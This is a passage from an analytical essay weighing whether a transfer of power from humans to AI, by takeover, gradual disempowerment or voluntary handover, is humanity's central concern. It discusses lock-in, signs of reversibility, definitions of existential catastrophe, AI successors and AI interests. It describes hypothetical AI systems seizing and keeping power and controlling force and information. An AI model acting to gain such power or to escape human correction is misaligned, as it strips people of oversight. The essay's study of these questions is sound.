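Hanson distinguishes two ways values might stop changing. A single power might take over and prevent any deviation, or nobody might take over and competition might gradually favour whichever values spread best. In *On Evolved Values*, published on Overcoming Bias, he predicts that with enough further evolution our descendants would know that they simply value having more descendants. If so, the values of whoever prevailed this century might eventually matter very little.

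People with other values might try to keep up with their rivals by gathering resources in the same way and using them differently later. In his 2025 talk *Can Goodness Compete?*, Carlsmith explains why this might fail against what he calls "locusts", beings that want only to grow and consume as fast as possible. Suppose burning up a whole galaxy gets you to the next one 1 percent faster. Anyone who wanted to use the galaxy for something would refuse, but a locust would do it immediately. Bargaining wouldn't help, because locusts don't mind the waste. Locusts would gain much less from their speed if settlers could easily defend what they already held, but nobody yet knows whether defense would be that easy.

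Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably require considerable control over competition, although he finds that much control frightening. Hanson worries more about the control, arguing that any central power strong enough to limit competition between values might itself fix those values permanently. Both dangers seem real, and reducing one tends to increase the other. Removing competition might not even preserve the values people have now. In *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, Millidge argues that harsh competition produced human values, and that creatures under less pressure tend to drift.

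This objection also counts against saying that AI would "determine" the future. If competition eventually selects the same values anyway, giving today's AI systems different aims would not change the outcome, so by the test of control neither people nor AI would determine it.

People may already lack control over the future. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, points out that nobody decided that farming would replace hunting and gathering, or that powerful states and widespread slavery would follow. He thinks that under strong competition or random drift no generation really chooses the future, so it is unclear what it would mean for humanity to "lose control" of it. People could still miss a rare opportunity to gain control by coordinating. They could also lose the influence they do have over what happens in the next few decades, which is reason enough to worry.

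Conclusion A is therefore most plausible for the period soon after a transfer of power. To determine the very long run as well, an AI would have to either suppress competition or keep winning without changing its aims. Both would be forms of lock-in. Conclusion A and Premise 4 are less separate than they look in the original list.

### Transfers that people could reverse

Handing work to AI does not by itself make people permanently powerless. Sienicki and Sienicki note that people may keep effective decision rights, ways to replace the AI, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. The loss becomes permanent when none of these offers a realistic way back. Several signs would help to tell the two situations apart:

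| What to check | People could probably take power back | They probably could not |
|---|---|---|
| **Essential services** | Staff regularly practise running them without the AI | Nobody has run them without it for years |
| **Replacements** | Independent systems could take over | Every alternative is a copy or successor of the same AI |
| **Force** | People control the army and the power supply to the chips | AI controls both |
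| **Information** | People can find out what is happening without asking the AI | Everything they know comes through it |
| **Past decisions** | People have overruled it on something important | They have the right to overrule it but never do |

A legal right to take power back is the weakest of these signs. A constitutional monarch may have the right to refuse a law, but using it could end the monarchy. Practice is much better evidence. A city that runs its water supply without AI for one week a year has shown that it can do so for at least that long. But a small test like this doesn't prove that the AI would also give back something it needed.

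The trend matters as much as the present position. If the city's staff can take over within a day now but would need a month in five years, the transfer is becoming harder to reverse even if the law hasn't changed. Lock-in escape velocity makes this more serious, because the point of no return could come while every item in the table still looks fairly good. People who wait for clear proof that they have lost control may get it too late to act.

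## The case that the transfer of power matters most

Premise 5 is that what becomes of people and the long-run future depends more on the transfer of power to AI than on AI's other effects, such as those on jobs, medicine and crime. Someone could reject this premise and still accept that power will pass to AI permanently.

The best reason to think the transfer of power matters most is that whoever has power decides how to handle every later problem. People who are still in charge can respond to mass unemployment with a new tax and try something else if it fails, whereas people who have lost power have to hope that AI will deal with it. Most mistakes about AI would be correctable, like the failed tax, but a mistake about power could leave people unable to correct any of the others.

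The premise also covers takeover, gradual disempowerment and handover, which happen in very different ways but all end with people no longer steering civilisation. A government that prepared only for a takeover could still lose control through ordinary competition, and Kulveit and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. They think it could even end in extinction, because people need a lot of the world's resources to flourish and would no longer have the power to keep them.

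A transfer of power is more likely than any one version of it because the term covers so many cases, but those cases include both a massacre and a peaceful referendum on handover. Premise 5 is only about how much depends on the transfer, so it could be true even if the transfer went very well. Calling the transfer the central concern, as Conclusion B does, also requires believing there is a substantial chance that it would go badly.

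### Existential catastrophe without extinction

In *The Precipice*, Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This includes extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and a permanent dystopia in which civilisation survives in a form with little or no value. Bostrom's definition similarly covers the permanent and drastic loss of potential for "desirable future development". If humanity permanently lost its potential under AI, that would therefore be an existential catastrophe even if people lived on comfortably.

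Sienicki and Sienicki list permanent disempowerment as a separate kind of existential outcome, and say it could happen while people stay prosperous. They accept that classifying it this way requires a judgement about which kinds of influence matter.

However, Ord's and Bostrom's definitions are about potential, and people could lose control without humanity losing its potential. *Are existential risks just about humanity* points out that Ord wanted "humanity" to include any new kinds of moral agents that people create. Bostrom's definition refers to intelligent life that began on Earth, which need not be our species. If AI systems were moral agents and built a wonderful civilisation, human disempowerment would not be an existential catastrophe under either definition.

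The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) reaches a similar view in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. Humans stand out among the species now on Earth for their high intelligence and unusually large capacity for wellbeing. She argues that, from an impartial point of view, replacement by AI with both qualities need not be a catastrophe. Even AI that felt nothing might avoid a catastrophe by creating many other beings with good lives.

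Greaves also notes that soon after a dictatorship used AI to take over the world, nobody could be sure that it would last, so nobody could know whether humanity's future was lost. One solution is to measure the catastrophe by how far it lowers the future's expected value. To take an invented example, suppose that a future that people steer is worth 100, and that AI takes power with an 80 percent chance of keeping it forever. If the AI's future is worth 10, the expected value falls to 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 100 = 28. If the AI's future is worth 90, it falls only to 92. The transfer is equally likely to be permanent in both cases, but by this measure only the first is a catastrophe.

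### Rival concerns

Extinction is the most familiar other candidate for what matters most. It is certainly permanent, and almost every moral view holds that the deaths of eight billion people matter. *Existential risk is badly named and leads to narrow focus* argues that preventing extinction would be a priority on most ethical views, while how much priority to give to preventing other losses of potential depends more on one's values.

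Greaves shows that philosophers disagree even about how bad extinction would be. If only effects on particular people matter, it is less clear that the absence of future generations is bad. Some philosophers care much more about preventing suffering than about adding happiness, and others think the remaining animals would be better off without us. She expects many people with these views to still count a permanent worldwide tyranny as a catastrophe. Killing everyone alive is terrible on almost any view, but whether the absence of future generations makes it even worse is about as controversial as whether losing power is bad.

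Losing power could also make human extinction more likely. Bales points out that people who care about humanity's survival currently make many of the decisions that affect it. A transfer of power to AI that didn't care would remove this protection. This is a good reason to treat the transfer as the more basic danger, but people could go extinct without one, for instance in a pandemic started on purpose.

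Such a pandemic is the best example of why deliberate misuse might deserve more attention. A group that wanted to cause one would need only a system that was good enough at biology and willing to help, not superhuman AI. Sienicki and Sienicki note that misuse can begin with AI working exactly as intended, so an obedient system could still be dangerous. Amadori and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI already treat biological and cyber weapons as red lines in their voluntary commitments.

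This is a strong argument that misuse is more urgent, because it could happen sooner, but a weaker one that misuse matters more in the long run. People have recovered from terrible plagues and wars, partly because the survivors were still in charge and could rebuild.

It is harder to show that the transfer of power matters more than the values AI ends up with. If two transfers were alike except that one AI wanted people to flourish and the other wanted their land, almost everything people care about would depend on which AI they got. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that aligned AI could be much less selfish and more competent than people, so refusing to hand it control might be a grave mistake.

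However, the importance of an AI's power depends on its values, and vice versa. An AI with bad values and no power can do little harm. In the extract from his book, Ord expects any near-term attempt to give AI human values to produce only a flawed copy, and thinks the flaws would matter more as the AI became able to change more of the world. People who kept control could correct such flaws after seeing their effects, which is the best reason to think the transfer of power matters most. But this reason applies only if they would choose to correct the flaws, and a dictator with obedient AI might prefer to keep them.

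Other critics think the debate distracts from harm AI is already doing. An essay in Public Seminar (2026) argues that talk of artificial general intelligence hides the "grievous social injustices and environmental damage" for which big AI companies are responsible. It says longtermists, philosophers who give great weight to the distant future, help hide this harm by calling such AI humanity's most important and perhaps most dangerous project.

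The best point in favour of this view is that these harms are certain, because people are suffering them now. That could justify working on them first even if the transfer would matter more. But the charge of distraction doesn't show that Premise 5 is false, because a claim can serve a company's interests and still be true.

Some present harms may also be small versions of the transfer of power. *Who's in Charge?*, the study of conversations with Claude, gives the example of someone who values a forest but has little time, so asks AI to write a public comment defending it. One comment does little damage, but *Who's in Charge?* warns that if people let AI make all their value judgements and act on them, they might become mere "substrates" through which AI lives.

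### Whether control matters in itself

Most of these comparisons treat power as a means to something else. Bales mostly sets aside whether disempowerment is bad, and allows that some cases might be desirable. He notes that a cruel dictator losing control of a society is different from a democracy losing it. According to Chin and colleagues, the philosopher Sven Nyholm has also challenged the assumption that controlling AI is good and losing control of it is bad.

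You can test whether you value human control for its own sake by imagining two futures in which everyone is equally healthy, happy and free to run their own life, but people steer civilisation in the first and AI steers it in the second. If you prefer the first, you value human control itself. You can then ask how much worse that future would have to get before you switched. Someone who prefers the first but would switch to cure one more disease values human control only a little.

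*When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) takes the opposite view, that no reward could make up for losing autonomy. It predicts that people will leave more and more decisions to AI until deciding anything for themselves seems illogical, because they would only get worse results. The claim that nothing could make up for this loss seems too strong. People accept less autonomy when they join an army or go into hospital, and many think it worthwhile. But soldiers and patients usually expect to get their autonomy back, so these examples are weaker evidence about a permanent loss.

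Personal autonomy also differs from control of civilisation. Most people have a lot of say over where they live and whom they marry, and almost none over the course of history. Someone whose vote has never decided an election might lose little if AI governed well and left her private life alone.

Many people want to belong to a group that governs itself. The newspaper that Kwame Nkrumah founded in colonial Ghana had the motto, "We prefer self-government with danger to servitude in tranquillity." Teslo makes a similar case about AI. She says a handover of power would leave people living comfortably in a civilisation whose direction they no longer decide, which she finds closer to dystopia than utopia. These examples are good evidence that people care about collective control, but they don't show that control matters more than survival. Nkrumah's supporters didn't have to choose between the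 two.

People who care only about results also have a reason to value human control. Ord wrote that humans are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons and arguments, so if humanity fails, the ability to push the world towards what is best or just may be lost. This is a good reason to keep people in charge while nobody knows whether AI can respond to moral reasons. It would be much weaker if AI turned out to respond to them better than people do.

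### People who would welcome AI successors

Some people think a transfer of power to AI would be worth celebrating. The roboticist Hans Moravec, in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, thought of intelligent machines as our descendants, who would eventually outgrow us. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, suggests in his talk *The future of AI* that we see AI as the inevitable next major stage in the universe's history. If so, he thinks, people should embrace it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". He also opposes centralised control based on fear, among both people and AI systems.

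In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Richard Sutton*, Sutton gave four reasons to think succession is inevitable: no single body speaks for humanity, researchers will work out how intelligence works, they will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will eventually gain resources and power. The fourth is close to Premise 2, so the argument is only as strong as that premise. An agreement between governments could also weaken the first. Even if succession were inevitable, that would not make it good, just as the inevitability of death does not make death good.

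On October 5, 2026, Elon Musk wrote on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands over to its main software. Musk had used the same image as a warning in a 2014 tweet, where he hoped that people were not "just the biological boot loader". Ginevra Davis quotes that tweet at the start of Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*.

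The AI researcher Gary Marcus took the new remark to mean that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines. But Musk's other statements suggest that he accepts human disempowerment, not necessarily extinction. Huxiu's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), a Chinese version of Musk's October interview with the biographer Walter Isaacson, reports that he still sees AI as a possible threat to human existence. He doesn't think people could control AI a million times as intelligent as they are, but expects it to observe them from a distance, as people watch chimpanzees in a nature reserve. He hopes that a curious AI would find human civilisation worth keeping. Life in such a reserve is close to what Russell and Bostrom warn about when they compare our future to that of gorillas.

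In *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026), Émile P. Torres objects that hardly anyone wants AI to take over. Torres argues that a tiny group is designing a future for everyone else without involving them, and hasn't thought enough about how the world would get from human to AI rule. Supporters might reply that people would come round once they understood how good life could be. Torres finds this highly dubious, since most people don't want to live as uploaded minds or build a civilisation across many galaxies.

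Most people would probably object to AI successors, though Torres's figure of about 8.3 billion opponents can't be literally true, since that is the whole population of the world. That is a strong reason not to impose such successors on them. It is a weaker reason to think that a future with AI successors would be bad, because most people can be wrong about that.

Torres also criticises Alexander for writing that a permanent ban on smarter-than-human AI would mean "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". Torres takes Alexander to mean that never building such AI would itself be an existential catastrophe. This is a difficulty for anyone who defines catastrophe as lost potential, because if humanity can reach its potential only with superhuman AI, keeping power by never building it could also be a terrible loss.

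### The interests of AI systems

The case for welcoming successors depends heavily on whether AI can have a good life. In a reply on X that Torres reproduces, Ball said Musk had suggested that AI models are moral patients, meaning their interests matter for their own sake. If this becomes true of many AI systems, the effects of a transfer on them matter as well as the effects on us. A future in which people kept control of billions of suffering AI systems might be worse than one in which those systems were free.

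But if AI can't feel anything, an AI civilisation might fill the galaxy with impressive machines that nobody is there to enjoy. By Greaves's standard, this would be an enormous loss unless the AI also created beings with good lives.

Having interests doesn't give anyone a right to rule. A small child's interests matter as much as an adult's, but nobody thinks the child should run the country. The interests of AI systems are therefore a reason to treat them well, whoever is in charge. Those interests support a transfer of power only if people can't be trusted to treat AI systems well, or if the systems would have much better lives if they were in charge.

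### Why one person says 5 percent and another 45

Suppose Ana and Ben both think there is a 50 percent chance that power will pass to AI. Ana thinks there is a 10 percent chance that such a transfer would be bad, while Ben thinks there is a 90 percent chance. Ana's estimate of the risk of a bad transfer is therefore 0.5 × 0.1 = 5 percent, and Ben's is 0.5 × 0.9 = 45 percent. Discussing how fast AI is improving might not bring their estimates any closer, because they already agree about the chance of a transfer.

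Ana and Ben may agree about what AI would do. Both might expect AI to treat people terribly in 10 percent of transfers. In another 80 percent, they might expect people to live well but never regain power, and in the last 10 percent to live well and later regain it. Ana counts only the terrible cases as bad, but Ben also counts those in which people never regain power. No experiment on AI could settle their disagreement, because it is about how much human control is worth.

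Their disagreement affects which policies they should support. Suppose a treaty would halve the chance of a transfer, to 25 percent:

| What the treaty would prevent | By Ana's estimates | By Ben's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| **Bad transfers** | 2.5 percentage points | 22.5 percentage points |
| **Good transfers** | 22.5 percentage points | 2.5 percentage points |

Ben should welcome the treaty. Ana might oppose it, unless she thinks that a future without a transfer would be about as good as one with a good transfer. Research that lowered the share of bad transfers from 10 to 5 percent would give her the same reduction in risk without preventing any good transfers.

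### What to do now

Other views about what matters most also lead to different priorities:

| What matters most | What to do now |
|---|---|
| **Human control for its own sake** | Keep the power to overrule AI, even where it decides better than people |
| **Avoiding extinction** | Hold back AI that might kill everyone, and prepare for pandemics and nuclear war from any cause |
| **AI's values** | Work on alignment, and on deciding which values AI should have |
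| **Misuse** | Limit access to dangerous abilities, and improve vaccines and computer security |
| **Present harms** | Make companies answer for the damage they do to workers, users and the environment |
| **Good lives for AI successors** | Find out whether AI can feel anything, and what would be good for it |

People with different priorities can support many of the same measures. A reliable way to switch AI off, for example, would help against extinction, bad values and loss of control. These people would disagree most sharply if a trustworthy AI were ready to govern. Someone who feared only extinction might accept its rule, while someone who valued human control for its own sake would probably refuse it.

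Even people who accept Premise 5 don't have to make AI their own priority. Vinding argues that a future dominated by AI could arrive gradually, over decades or even centuries, and that power might be spread across an economy of machines. Someone hoping to influence the system that ended up in charge would first have to guess which one it would be, whereas laws, institutions and widely shared values could affect many systems at once. He also recommends building up money, knowledge and social movements that people can use later, when they know more. He thinks people shouldn't overlook these other approaches, but he doesn't consider work on AI safety a mistake.

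This is logically right, because how much an outcome matters differs from how much anyone can do about it. Suppose the transfer matters 100 times as much as the quality of a country's courts, but a particular lawyer is 1,000 times as likely to make a difference to the courts as to the transfer. She would then do ten times as much good by working on the courts. Better courts might also help keep AI companies within the law.

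Whether to follow Vinding's advice, and how far, depends a lot on timing. He wrote in 2022, when he thought sudden change was quite unlikely, and AI has improved very fast since. If the AI Futures Project is right to expect superhuman AI researchers in 2027, a broad campaign to improve society's values would probably come too late to affect the first of them, and money saved for later might never be useful. If the expert panel's median date of 2050 is closer to the truth, such a campaign would have more than twenty years to work.
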